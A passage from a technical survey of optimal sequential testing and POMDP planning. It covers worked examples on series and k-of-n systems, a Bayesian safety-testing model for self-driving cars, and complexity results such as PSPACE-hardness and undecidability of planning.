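| Grid of beliefs | 0.3050 and 0.7060 | 4.50 | 0.4 |
| Markov chain and search | 0.3045 and 0.7046 | 4.50 | 0.5 |
| Simulation and search | 0.3089 and 0.7014 | 4.97 | 255 |
| Wald-type approximation | 0.1544 and 0.8349 | 6.34 | 0.2 |

The exact method builds the set of alpha vectors step by step until the thresholds stop changing. The grid method stores the cost only at evenly spaced beliefs, interpolates between neighbours, and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. The Markov-chain method starts with a guess at the two thresholds and uses matrix algebra to compute the probability of stopping at each one and the expected number of tests before stopping. A search routine then adjusts the thresholds until the cost stops falling. Simulation estimates the same quantities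 from random trials.

With a one-dimensional belief, a grid is good enough, since it matched the exact cost in less than a second. The Wald-type approximation had a higher average cost than guessing without testing, which would cost 5 on the same average. The cost per test is high in this problem, so the best policy runs only a few tests and the overshoot is large. The approximation improves as the cost per test falls. At 0.1 it came within 4% of the best method, and at 0.01 all the methods that Cui ran were within 3% of each other.

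Each hypothesis beyond the second adds a dimension to the belief, so a grid soon becomes too large. Wang's *Optimal Sequential Multi-class Diagnosis* avoids this problem for many common kinds of data. For example, if an inspector must decide which of twenty possible defect rates a production line has, the belief has twenty entries, but the number of items inspected and the number of defects found determine all of them. Wang proves that one or two numbers are enough for normal, binomial and Poisson observations, however many hypotheses there are, so a computer can find the best policy exactly. When the diagnosis had to be quick, that policy did significantly better than a standard heuristic with a separate threshold for each hypothesis, especially if some hypotheses were hard to tell apart.

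### Series systems

A series system works only if all its components work, so a single failure settles the matter. Suppose a machine has three components that fail independently, and that the tests make no errors:

| Component | Cost of the test | Probability of failure | Cost divided by failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Battery | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Motor | 10 | 0.4 | 25 |

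The best policy is to test in increasing order of the last column. The tester tests the fuse first, then the battery if the fuse works (probability 0.7), then the motor if both work (probability 0.63). The expected cost is 3 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.63 × 10 = 10.70. Starting with the cheapest test gives the order battery, fuse, motor, which costs 11.00. Starting with the component most likely to fail gives motor, fuse, battery, which costs 12.64.

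The proof compares two neighbours in the order. Let components i and j stand next to each other, with costs cᵢ and cⱼ and failure probabilities qᵢ and qⱼ, and let R be the probability that everything before them works. The pair adds this much to the expected cost:

```
i before j:   R × [cᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) cⱼ]
j before i:   R × [cⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) cᵢ]
difference:   R × (cᵢ qⱼ − cⱼ qᵢ)
```

The difference is negative exactly when cᵢ/qᵢ is smaller than cⱼ/qⱼ, so the component with the smaller ratio should come first. Swapping the two does not change the expected cost of the other tests. Earlier tests are unaffected, and the tester reaches later ones only if both i and j work, which has the same probability in either order. Any order not sorted by increasing ratio contains two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them never raises the expected cost. Repeating such swaps produces the sorted order,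 which is therefore optimal.

For example, if the initial order is motor, fuse, battery, swapping the motor and the fuse reduces the cost by 10 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.4 = 1.80, to 10.84. Swapping the motor and the battery then reduces it by 0.7 × (10 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.14, to 10.70.

An adaptive policy cannot do better than a fixed order, because the tester chooses the next test only while every result so far has been a pass. These choices lie on a single path through the decision tree, which gives a fixed order.

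A parallel system works if at least one component works, and the tester sorts the components by cost divided by the probability of working. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists some of the names for this version, including pipelined filter ordering, selection ordering and satisficing search.

The ratio also handles some nested systems. The machine in the introduction works if component 2 works together with at least one of components 1 and 3. For two-level systems like this one, Ünlüyurt describes an exact method that tests each inner group as a block. The block of components 1 and 3 costs 1.5 to test on average and fails with probability 0.25, so its ratio is 6. Component 2 costs 1 and fails with probability 0.5, so its ratio is 2 and it comes first. If testing component 2 costs 10 instead, its ratio is 20 and the block comes first. These are the policies that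 cost 1.75 and 9 in the introduction. For three levels, Ünlüyurt reports an exact method only when all components are identical.

All of this assumes that the tester knows the failure probabilities, though small errors in them usually raise the expected cost only slightly. If the motor fails with probability 0.55, its ratio is 18 and it should come before the battery, but testing it last raises the expected cost only from 10.63 to 10.70. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (Tan and Nagarajan, 2026) considers a tester who knows only an interval for each probability and wants to keep the worst-case expected cost low. This is still easy in a series system. Testing lasts longest when components are most reliable, so the worst case is always the lowest failure probability in each interval, and the tester can sort by the ratio at those values.

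When components are not independent and one's failure makes another's more likely, finding the best order is NP-hard even for a series system. The ratio rule also fails if the tester can run several tests in a batch with a shared fixed cost.

### Systems that need k working components out of n

A k-out-of-n system works if at least k of its n components work. A doctor who needs four positive results out of ten faces the same problem. Testing can stop after k successes or n − k + 1 failures.

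The tester does not know which of these will happen, and the two call for different orders. *The Stochastic Score Classification Problem* (Gkenosis, Grammel and colleagues, 2018) describes the exact method and credits it to Salloum, Ben-Dov and Breuer. The method starts from what the tester would do if the answer were known but still had to be proved. The cheapest way to prove that the system works is to test components in increasing order of cost divided by success probability until k have worked. The cheapest way to prove that it has failed is to test them in increasing order of cost divided by failure probability until n − k + 1 have failed.

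If the system works, proving it takes at least k tests, so the tester will run the first k on that list and can run them in any order. If the system has failed, the tester will likewise run the first n − k + 1 tests on the other list. The two groups contain n + 1 tests in total, but there are only n components, so at least one component is in both. Testing it first adds no cost whether the system works or not. The tester then repeats the step on the remaining n − 1 components, with either k − 1 or k successes still needed.

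Suppose three medical tests each cost 1 and come back positive with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and two positives mean high risk. The 0.5 test is among the two most likely to be positive and also among the two most likely to be negative, so the doctor should start with it. After a positive, the 0.9 test is the most likely to give a second positive, and after a negative, the 0.1 test is the most likely to confirm low risk. The expected cost is 2.1. The best fixed order costs 2.5 on average, because the doctor has to choose the second test before seeing the first result.

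Adapting to the results helps here, unlike in a series system. *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions* (Nielsen, Rohwedder and Schewior, 2025) gives larger versions of this example. With ten tests that are almost always positive, ten that are almost always negative, one that is equally likely to be either, and a threshold of eleven positives, the adaptive policy costs about 11 on average and the best fixed order about 16. As the groups grow, the ratio of the fixed order's cost to the adaptive policy's approaches 3/2, the largest possible when all tests cost the same. Nielsen and colleagues proved that with unequal costs the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2 but never exceed it.

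A tester who prefers a fixed order, perhaps because it is simpler to carry out, can get within that factor of 2 by alternating between the two lists, with an adjustment for test costs. The best fixed order is harder to find than the best adaptive policy: no exact polynomial-time method is known, and nobody has shown that the problem is NP-hard. Uncertain probabilities are also harder to handle than in a series system, because a higher failure probability brings one stopping point closer and pushes the other away, so no single set of values is always the worst. For tests of equal cost, Tan and Nagarajan found a fixed order whose worst-case cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

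### A safety record as two counts

A series system has only two possible answers, but the failure rate of a new product can be any positive number, so the tester's belief is a probability density over failure rates. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) nevertheless solved a problem of this kind exactly in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*. They had self-driving cars in mind, but their model covers any product whose maker must show a regulator that hazardous events, such as crashes, are rare enough.

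In this model, each test is a drive of fixed length, and the number of events in it follows a Poisson distribution with an unknown average λ. The belief about λ is a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/β. After n more tests with k events, Bayes' rule gives another Gamma distribution, with parameters α + k and β + n. The belief can therefore be tracked with two running totals, K events in N tests.

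The regulator sets a reference rate and a credibility level, say 95%, and accepts the product once the probability that λ is below the reference rate reaches that level. If the reference rate is one event per test, this probability is

```
P(λ ≤ 1) = 1 − e^(−N) × (1 + N + N²/2! + ... + N^(K−1)/(K−1)!)
```

At the 95% level, a record with one event needs 3 tests, one with two events needs 5, and one with ten events needs 16. A product with ten events in 16 tests therefore has enough tests, while a product with one event in 2 tests has too few, even though its observed event rate is lower.

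Each quarter the maker chooses how many tests to run. Reaching the required credibility earns a reward of η, a number between 0 and 1, and each event carries a penalty of 1 − η. Dynamic programming works backward over the possible values of K and N. Both counts could grow forever, but n tests carry an expected penalty of (1 − η) × n × K/N and can earn at most η, so it is never worthwhile to run more than η/(1 − η) × N/K tests in the final quarter. With η = 0.95 and one event for every two tests, that limit is 38. Morton and colleagues also prove that once the record is bad enough that the best policy has a value of zero, more events leave the value at zero, so the computation can stop there.

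They asked when a maker should keep testing a product whose observed rate is already above the reference. A myopic maker, who values only the coming quarter, should do so only if the reward for proving safety is worth at least about 350 events at the 90% level, 1,800 at 95% and 25,200 at 99%. They consider such high values unrealistic, especially if the events are deaths, and conclude that a maker with a poor record should not try to prove safety in one burst of tests.

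These ratios are probably too high. To predict the events in the next n tests, Morton and colleagues add up n separate predictions, as if λ were drawn afresh for each test, although λ is fixed in their model. Suppose a product had two events in its only test. At the 95% level, the maker needs four more tests without an event, and expects eight events in them. Under the paper's formula, the chance of four event-free tests is 1/256, which requires a ratio of 2,048. If λ is unknown but fixed, an event-free first test makes the next one more likely to be event-free too. The chance rises to 1/25, and a ratio of 200 is enough. The same correction lowers the ratio for this record to 96 at the 90% level and 588 at 99%. A maker would still have to value approval at about a hundred events or more, so the advice still holds, but the case for it is weaker than the published figures suggest.

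The longer-term policies use the same formula, so their direction is more reliable than their size. When the maker plans over five quarters but expects no improvement and has no earlier evidence, the best policy never tests a product whose observed rate exceeds the reference. It sometimes tests such products if the maker expects engineers to improve them between quarters, or has other evidence that they are safer than their records suggest. As the weight on next quarter's reward rose from 0.5 to 1, the share of records at which the maker should test rose from 9% to 13%, while the average number of tests fell from 3.20 to 2.16. The largest test programmes are for products with a low observed rate and few tests so far.

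Evidence from simulation or from an earlier product can be used to set the starting belief. A starting belief with a mean of 0.5 events per test and a variance of 0.1 counts the same as five tests with 2.5 events. Such evidence can shorten road testing if it indicates a rate well below the reference. If it indicates a rate only slightly below, precise evidence helps, but moderately uncertain evidence can lengthen testing.

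The model leaves out the cost of testing, which most testers want to reduce, and assumes that test drives cover all driving conditions evenly. Rare events also still require very long test drives. Morton and colleagues give a human fatality rate of 0.70 per 100 million km, or one death per 143 million km. By the formula above, a car with one death on its record would need to drive about 430 million km to show at the 95% level that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo, which had then driven further than any other company, had covered just over four million miles.

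### Tests that can be run only once

The first three cases rely on special structure in the tests or the hypotheses. In *Diagnose and Decide*, Amato and Brunskill assume much less. They allow any number of hypotheses, any number of different tests and any final decisions, with all costs in the same unit. The noise is persistent, so the tester runs each test at most once, and the results of different tests are independent given the hypothesis.

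Under these assumptions, the order of the results does not affect the belief, so the introduction's count of 3ⁿ situations for n two-outcome tests also applies to noisy tests. With L outcomes per test, T tests lead to at most (L + 1)^T beliefs. Amato and Brunskill prove that the time needed is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, the number of decisions, T and (L + 1)^(T + 1).

This is polynomial in the number of test outcomes only while the number of tests, T, stays fixed. Four tests with two outcomes each give 81 beliefs, and four tests with twenty outcomes each give 194,481. The number of beliefs grows much faster as tests are added. Ten tests with two outcomes each give 59,049 beliefs, and fifty give about 7 × 10²³. The result improves on the general POMDP, where the number of reachable beliefs grows with every possible sequence of actions and observations, but it does not give a polynomial-time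 algorithm when the number of tests grows.

For that reason their program searches forward from the initial belief instead of listing every belief, and uses bounds to skip tests that cannot lower the expected cost. At each belief it compares the expected cost of deciding now with an optimistic estimate of the total cost if it runs each remaining test, and drops any test whose estimate is no lower. In the factory, shipping a part whose probability of a fault is below 0.025 has an expected cost of less than 2.5. A test costs 2.5, so the search can drop it without considering the possible results. This method, called branch and bound, finds the exact optimum if it runs to the end, and before then it gives a bound on how far the current policy can be from the best.

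Amato and Brunskill compared it with two greedy rules and with POMCP, a general POMDP planner that relies on random simulation. One greedy rule takes the test or decision with the best expected value one step ahead. The other picks tests for the information they give about the decision the tester would make after seeing every result, so it can run tests that are not worth their cost.

| Problem | Greedy rules | POMCP | Exact search |
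|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition: which of three objects, if any, is in an image; the tests are computer-vision methods | Clearly worse | Did not get near the optimum | Near the optimum quickly, then exact, within 3 seconds |
| Colon cancer: six patient states and four tests, from a stool test to a colonoscopy | Fairly good, but thousands of dollars worse than the optimum | Near the optimum quickly | Best result, in under half a second |
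| Artificial problem: 50 tests, 51 hypotheses and 52 decisions | Good but not optimal | Almost the same as the exact search | Up to 2,000 seconds, with a bound on the error |

The first two problems are small enough for the theorem to explain the result. The colon-cancer problem has only four tests and therefore few beliefs, so a doctor has no reason to settle for an approximation. A solver built for a broader class of POMDPs took more than an hour on a problem with eight two-outcome tests, nine hypotheses and nine decisions, even though that problem has only 6,561 reachable beliefs.

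The theorem does not explain the 50-test result. No computer can go through 7 × 10²³ beliefs, so the search must have discarded almost all of them. How much it can discard depends on the costs of the tests, because it can rule out expensive tests early but has to explore long combinations of cheap, weak ones. Amato and Brunskill do not report the costs they used, and they tried one artificial problem of this size. Their result shows that some 50-test problems can be solved exactly, but exact search may fail on a different set of 50 tests.

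## Why planning in a general POMDP is intractable

Exact search may not finish when there are many tests, so it would be useful to have a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best policy for any POMDP with a limited horizon. Dynamic programming does this when the decision-maker can see the state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that when the state is hidden, such an algorithm could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, so it almost certainly does not exist.

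### Turning a formula into a POMDP

The proof starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Every variable in such a formula is either true or false. The formula has a list of clauses, such as "x or y", which must all hold, and each variable comes with a quantifier, "there is" or "for every". For example:

```
for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)
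```

This formula is true because y can always be the opposite of x. Swapping the quantifiers ("there is a y such that for every x") makes the formula false, because a single y would have to be the opposite of both values of x.

Any formula with m clauses can become a POMDP with these steps:

1. Chance draws one of the m clauses, each with probability 1/m. The decision-maker, or planner, never sees which.
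2. The process goes through the variables in order. The planner chooses the value of each "there is" variable. A coin toss sets each "for every" variable, and the planner sees the result.
3. The planner pays a penalty of 1 if the drawn clause does not hold at the end.

In the example, the coin sets x and the planner then sets y. Four cases are equally likely:

| Drawn clause | x | y that avoids the penalty |
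|---|---|---|
| x or y | true | either |
| x or y | false | true |
| not x or not y | true | false |
| not x or not y | false | either |

The planner should make y true when x is false, in case the first clause was drawn, and make y false when x is true, in case the second was drawn. This policy never incurs a penalty. With the quantifiers reversed, the planner has to set y before the coin toss for x. Either choice of y leads to a penalty in one of the four combinations of x and clause, so the expected penalty is 1/4.

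The argument works only if the clause stays hidden. A planner who knew the clause could avoid the penalty in the reversed version by making y true for the first clause and false for the second, even though that formula is false.

The same reasoning applies to every formula. Each combination of clause and coin tosses has a positive probability, so a policy with an expected penalty of zero never incurs a penalty. Since the planner does not know the clause, its choices must satisfy every clause, however the coins land. Such a policy exists exactly when the formula is true, so an algorithm that could decide whether the lowest expected penalty is zero could also decide whether the formula is true.

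The POMDP is small even when the number of policies is huge. Suppose a formula has 50 clauses and 20 variables, which the coin and the planner set alternately. The state records only the clause, the current variable, the last coin toss and whether the clause already holds, so the POMDP needs only about 4,000 states. But the planner's last choice can depend on ten coin tosses. The planner may have to choose in 2,046 different situations, which allows 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits.

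Planning with a limited horizon is also in PSPACE, by the branch-by-branch search described in the introduction, so the problem is PSPACE-complete. This assumes that the horizon is written in unary, so that a horizon of 1,000 steps adds 1,000 symbols to the input rather than four digits. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that, as far as they know, the complexity is open when the horizon is written in binary.

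*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses the 1987 result to prove that planning stays PSPACE-hard for a range of objectives that account for risk as well as expected reward.

The planner in the construction sees every coin toss perfectly and only the clause is hidden from it, so the hardness does not come from noisy observations. But the planner's actions also set variables, which changes the state. A factory that repairs its machine between inspections has a problem of this general kind. Tests never change the state, so the proof does not show that pure testing is PSPACE-hard. The next section covers the hardness of testing problems.

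### Planning without a time limit

With an unlimited horizon, the problem becomes undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) derived this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* from an older result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string of symbols. At each symbol it moves to its next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the current state. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state.

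A probabilistic finite automaton is a POMDP in which the planner receives no observations. The symbols are the actions, and a string is a complete plan. Asking whether any plan succeeds with probability above 1/2 is therefore the same as asking whether the automaton accepts any string with probability above 1/2. No algorithm can answer this for every automaton. Nasu and Honda proved this in 1969, and Condon and Lipton found an independent proof twenty years later. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents both proofs.

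Condon and Lipton's proof uses a simple computer, the two-counter machine, which can carry out any computation although it stores only its current state, from a finite set, and two whole numbers. No algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it halts. The proof builds an automaton that reads a string describing a complete run, in which a block of repeated symbols represents each counter value. The automaton can check that the states follow the machine's rules, but its finite memory cannot hold a number of unlimited size, so it cannot directly check that two blocks have the right lengths.

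The automaton compares block lengths by tossing coins. Suppose two blocks should be equally long but have 10 and 22 symbols. The automaton tosses a red coin twice for every symbol in the first block and an orange coin twice for every symbol in the second, for 20 and 44 tosses. It also tosses a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in both blocks, for 32 tosses each. It only has to remember whether each coin has ever landed tails.

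If the blocks were equally long, all four coins would have the same number of tosses, so red or orange would be as likely as blue or green to land heads every time. With blocks of 10 and 22 symbols, the red coin has far fewer tosses than the others. It lands heads every time with probability 2⁻²⁰, while the probability that blue or green does so is at most 2 × 2⁻³² = 2⁻³¹, so the ratio is at least 2¹¹ = 2,048. The automaton also tracks the difference in length modulo 12, which exposes any difference that is not a multiple of 12. Any undetected difference is therefore at least 12 symbols, which guarantees a ratio of at least 2,048.

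Most comparisons give no verdict because every coin lands tails at some point. The automaton therefore reads many copies of the same run and waits for one in which every comparison gives a verdict and all the verdicts agree. It accepts the string if a copy passes, and rejects it if ten copies fail first. Rote shows that if the machine halts, some string is accepted with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, the automaton rejects every string with probability at least 0.99. An algorithm that could distinguish a success probability of 0.99 from one of 0.01 would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can approximate the success probability even roughly.

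Planning can be undecidable even when the model is small. Rote proves undecidability for one fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 symbols when only the starting probabilities vary. The corresponding planning problem has 11 hidden states and 53 actions, and the planner knows every probability.

The strings in the proof are extremely long, however. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) copies, which is more than 10¹⁵ for five steps. If the length of the plan is limited, the problem is decidable.

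Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) show in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that probabilistic planning is undecidable when the horizon is infinite or indefinite and the planner has only probabilistic information about the state. The result covers total reward with or without discounting, average reward per step, and the avoidance of bad states. It settles a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open in 1987.

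Discounting makes approximation possible because distant rewards add little to the total. If each step earns at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the rewards after step 104 add less than 0.1, so a planner can solve the problem for 104 steps and ignore the rest. It is still undecidable whether the best total exceeds an exact threshold, because the two may be equal, and no finite accuracy can confirm that.

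Planning can be undecidable even with discounting if a policy is judged by its average result in a fixed worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* proves that, in this discounted setting, it is undecidable whether any policy can make that average exceed zero, even when there are no observations.

Most testers also avoid the problem, because tests cost money. In the factory example, scrapping every part without a test costs 16 on average and a test costs 2.5, so a policy that averages more than 6.4 tests is worse than not testing. Very long runs of tests are therefore unlikely under the best policy, and a tester can make the loss from limiting the number of tests as small as desired by setting the limit high enough. This argument does not apply to an owner who inspects and repairs the same machine indefinitely and wants the lowest average cost per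 month.

### Settling for an approximation

A tester may be content with a near-optimal policy. The 1987 construction seems to allow this, because the planner's expected penalty may be very small even when the formula is false. With 10 clauses and 20 coin tosses, the penalty may apply to only one clause after one sequence of tosses, which has a chance of 1 in 10 × 2²⁰, or about one in ten million.

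But nothing limits the size of the penalty. Suppose it is 10 billion and the process has 40 steps that each cost 1. The lowest expected cost is 40 if the formula is true and at least 994 if it is false. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 20 of the optimum could therefore decide whether the formula is true. The larger penalty adds only ten digits to the description of the POMDP, and the same argument works for any constant factor. Approximating the lowest expected cost of a general POMDP to within a constant factor is therefore PSPACE-hard too. The argument needs a loss far larger than the cost of an action, so it does not apply to the factory, where the worst loss equals the cost of 40 tests.

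Raising the stakes does not help when the planner earns rewards instead of paying costs. A planner who succeeds with probability 0.9999999 earns almost as much as one who always succeeds, however large the reward. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2001), therefore had to build POMDPs in which a true formula leads to a much higher reward than a false one. They considered algorithms that guarantee some fixed fraction of the best possible reward, however small, in polynomial time. Their results for a limited horizon and non-negative rewards depend on what the planner can use:

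- If the policy uses only the current observation, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. Even finding a policy that is at least as good as the average policy of this type is out of reach.
- If the policy uses the current observation and the time, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, even when the planner sees nothing and the policy is just a list of actions.
- If the policy uses the whole history, no such algorithm exists unless P = PSPACE. This result concerns the value of the best policy, because the policy itself may be too long to write down.

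For a planner who sees nothing, the proof can start from a formula with ten clauses and only "there is" variables. As before, chance draws a clause in secret and the planner sets the variables. If no setting satisfies the whole formula, the planner wins with probability at most 0.9. Lusena and colleagues string together 100 copies of this game and give a reward of 1 only if the planner wins them all. The planner can then guarantee a reward of 1 if some setting satisfies the formula, but otherwise its expected reward is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

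Proving hardness for planners that use the whole history requires a stronger tool. Shamir's work on interactive proofs (1992) turns any problem in PSPACE into a game against coin tosses that the best player wins almost always or almost never, depending on the answer to the problem. The POMDP has to check whether the final values satisfy the whole formula, but storing all the values would take exponentially many states. Instead, the process goes through the clauses and has the planner repeat the value of each variable. To keep the planner from changing its answers between clauses, the process secretly picks one variable and value at random at the start and stores them. A planner that contradicts the stored value after setting the variable goes to a state with no further rewards. Lusena and colleagues prove that, with n variables, cheating adds at most 2n to the total reward however often the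 game repeats, so the gain becomes negligible with enough repetitions.

A tester might instead accept a policy within a fixed amount of the best, say 5 units of reward. Lusena and colleagues show that finding one is no easier when rewards have no upper limit. If we multiply every reward by 1,000, a policy within 5 units of the best is within 0.005 in the original units, so a fast algorithm with a fixed error would let us quickly find a policy with as small an error as we want.

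There are exceptions when the rewards are bounded and each observation leaves few possible states. Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko for problems in which the planner tries to reach a goal and each observation is compatible with at most q states. For any fixed q, an algorithm can come within a fixed error of the best probability of success in polynomial time. Sequential testing is similar when every test result leaves only a few possible hypotheses.

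### Special cases with one known model

Many practical problems are more restricted than a general POMDP. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) classifies the complexity of several restricted types with a limited horizon. The middle column of the table is for a planner who knows all the probabilities. The last column is for a planner who has a list of candidate models and wants the best worst-case result across them.

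| What the planner sees | One known model | Worst case over several models |
|---|---|---|
| The state, always | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Any observations, but neither they nor the transitions involve chance | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The state, with the same probability everywhere, and otherwise nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete in general |
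| The state, with a probability that depends on the state, and otherwise nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The state at times, and otherwise a partial or noisy signal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Partial or noisy signals only | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A POMDP without observations models a tester who must choose all actions before seeing any result, so a plan is a list of actions. Computing a list's expected cost takes polynomial time, but finding the best list is NP-hard, because "there is" variables alone can express an NP-complete problem.

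If the transitions and observations are deterministic, only the starting state is uncertain. Under a given policy, each starting state leads to a single sequence of actions and observations, so a policy for 100 possible starting states needs at most 100 branches. Such a policy is short enough to write down and check, which puts the problem in NP. Sequential testing is a problem of this kind when the tests are error-free and the hypotheses are listed explicitly. But the list can be impractically long. A machine with 40 components that each work or fail has about 10¹² hypotheses.

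Some sensors give the exact state when they work and nothing when they fail. With such a sensor, the planner's belief depends only on the last state seen and the actions since then, so the best policy is a table with an entry for each combination of last state seen, time of that sighting and current time. For 10 states and 20 steps, the table has fewer than 4,000 entries, but Bovy and colleagues prove that finding the best table is NP-complete, whether or not the sensor's failure rate depends on the state.

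Planning is PSPACE-hard again if the planner sees the exact state only at some steps and receives a partial signal at the others, as when a factory sometimes opens the machine and otherwise judges it by its output. The belief then depends on every signal since the state was last seen, so no short table describes the policy.

The proof of this last result takes the POMDP built from a formula and reveals the state with probability 1/2 at each step. Over 20 steps, the planner never sees the state in about one run in a million. A policy with a penalty of exactly zero has to handle that case perfectly, so it has to solve the formula. A planner who tolerates a small error can handle that case badly, so the hardness of the exact problem implies little about approximation here. A later section covers the conditions under which quasipolynomial time is enough for a near-optimal policy.

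Limiting the policy's memory also makes planning easier. If the policy can use only the current observation and the time, or a fixed number of memory states, the problem is NP-complete. A clinic that needs a short written protocol therefore has a smaller search problem than one seeking the best possible policy, but the protocol may perform worse.

The factory's scanner fits none of the easier rows, because it can flag or clear any part, whether good or faulty. The factory's problem is still easy, because it has only two hypotheses.

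### Several candidate models

Testers seldom know the exact error rates of their tests. A factory may have two estimates of its scanner's accuracy from different suppliers. If it can assign a probability to each, it can include which estimate is correct in the hidden state, which gives an ordinary POMDP with twice as many states.

If the factory has no such probabilities, it can look for the policy that does best in its worst model. Brice and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, both exactly and approximately, the same class as planning with one model. They also show that the best policy may have to be random. In their example, the planner does not know which of two states the process starts in. Action b earns 1 in the first state and action a earns 1 in the second, so committing to either action may earn nothing. Tossing a coin between a and b guarantees an average of 0.5.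 Tossing a coin between two other actions, c and d, guarantees an average of 0.75, although neither is the best action in either state.

With n candidate models, a planner never needs to randomize over more than n deterministic policies. This limit keeps the general problem in PSPACE. It also keeps planning without observations, and planning with no chance events after the start, in NP, because one can write down the n short policies and find the best mixture quickly.

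When the planner can see the state, planning takes polynomial time if the model is known but is PSPACE-complete if the model could be any of several, because the unknown model takes the place of the hidden clause. Bovy and colleagues prove that this holds even when the models have the same transitions and rewards and differ only in the label the planner sees for each state.

When only a sensor's reliability is uncertain, the difficulty of planning depends on whether that reliability varies with the state. If the sensor reveals the state with the same unknown probability everywhere, the worst model is the one with the lowest probability, because seeing the state more often never hurts the planner. Planning for that model is enough, and the problem stays in NP. This resembles the series systems in the previous section, where the lowest failure probabilities are always the worst case. If the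 probability depends on the state, no single model is always the worst, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. A tester who is unsure how often a scanner gives a reading can plan for the lowest rate, provided that the rate is the same for faulty and good parts.

Extra memory can, unexpectedly, make the best policy easier to find. For a planner who sees nothing and has n candidate models, finding the best policy is NP-complete if the policy has at least n memory states. If it is limited to cn states, for any fixed c between 0 and 1, the problem becomes complete for ∃ℝ, a class between NP and PSPACE that contains problems about whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. With enough memory, the policy can pick one of n lists of actions at random and remember which one it is following. With less, the planner has to divide the randomness among the steps, which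 makes the calculation harder.

### Many histories and many-dimensional beliefs

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two sources of the difficulty, the curse of history and the curse of dimensionality. The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten repeatable tests that have two outcomes each, every step adds one of 20 test-result pairs, so there are about 10¹³ possible histories after ten steps.

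A planner can avoid tracking histories by working with beliefs, but a belief has one entry per hidden state. A grid that records each probability in steps of 0.01 needs 101 points for two hypotheses, 5,151 for three and about 4.3 trillion for ten. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of hypotheses, even if the horizon is short.

A problem can be subject to one curse and still be easy to solve. Twenty runs of the factory's test can give more than a million sequences of results, but these lead to only 21 beliefs. The kidney-disease problem has several health states but few reachable beliefs.

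The POMDPs built from formulas combine the two. The planner's belief depends only on which clauses already hold. With 10 clauses there are at most 1,024 possibilities, and dynamic programming solves the problem quickly however many coin tosses there are, so hard cases need many clauses as well as many variables. The curse of history arises even without observations, because a planner who sees nothing still has exponentially many action sequences to consider, which is why that case remains NP-hard.

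According to Dobson and colleagues, research on easier cases has followed two corresponding lines. One assumes that the reachable beliefs are few or close together, so a small set of them can represent the rest. The other assumes that old observations lose their influence, so a short recent history is enough to estimate the belief.

Like NP-hardness, these results concern the worst case, so none gives a minimum solving time for any particular POMDP. The results about P, NP and PSPACE also rest on the unproved assumption that these classes differ, while the undecidability result does not. Lusena and colleagues say that existing algorithms will be both fast and close to optimal on many instances, and that only a guarantee for every instance is out of reach. A tester with a specific catalogue of tests therefore has to try an algorithm and measure how far its policy can be from optimal.

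## Which testing problems are provably hard

The PSPACE-hardness proof for general POMDPs does not cover pure testing, because tests leave the hidden state unchanged. Some testing problems are easy to solve, such as testing a series system with independent components. Each kind of testing problem therefore needs its own proof.

### Identifying one hypothesis with perfect tests

Theorists have worked most on the optimal decision tree problem. Gupta, Nagarajan and Ravi (2010), in *Approximation Algorithms for Optimal Decision Trees and Adaptive TSP Problems*, define it with m diseases, a probability for each disease and a cost for each test. Each test is always positive for a known subset of the diseases and negative for the others. The goal is to test until only one disease is possible, at the lowest expected total cost.

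Hyafil and Rivest (1976) proved in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* that this is NP-hard, even when all diseases are equally likely and all tests cost the same. They start from a problem called exact cover by 3-sets. Given a list of items and a list of triples of those items, can one choose triples that contain every item exactly once? *Decision Tree*, a teaching note on the proof, describes how to turn any such question into a testing problem:

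1. Make every item a disease, and add three extra diseases, a, b and c, that belong to no triple.
2. For every triple, add a test that is positive for its three diseases.
3. For every disease, add a test that is positive for that disease alone.

For each disease, count the tests needed to identify it, and add up these counts. The tester wants the smallest total, because dividing it by the number of diseases gives the average number of tests. No test is positive for more than three diseases, so each test can split at most three off from the remaining candidates. With n candidates left, the total is therefore at least f(n), where

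```
f(1) = 0,  f(2) = 2,  f(3) = 5
f(n) = n + min over i = 1, 2, 3 of [ f(i) + f(n − i) ]   for n ≥ 4
```

The n at the front counts the current test once for each candidate. The formula gives f(6) = 16 and f(9) = 30.

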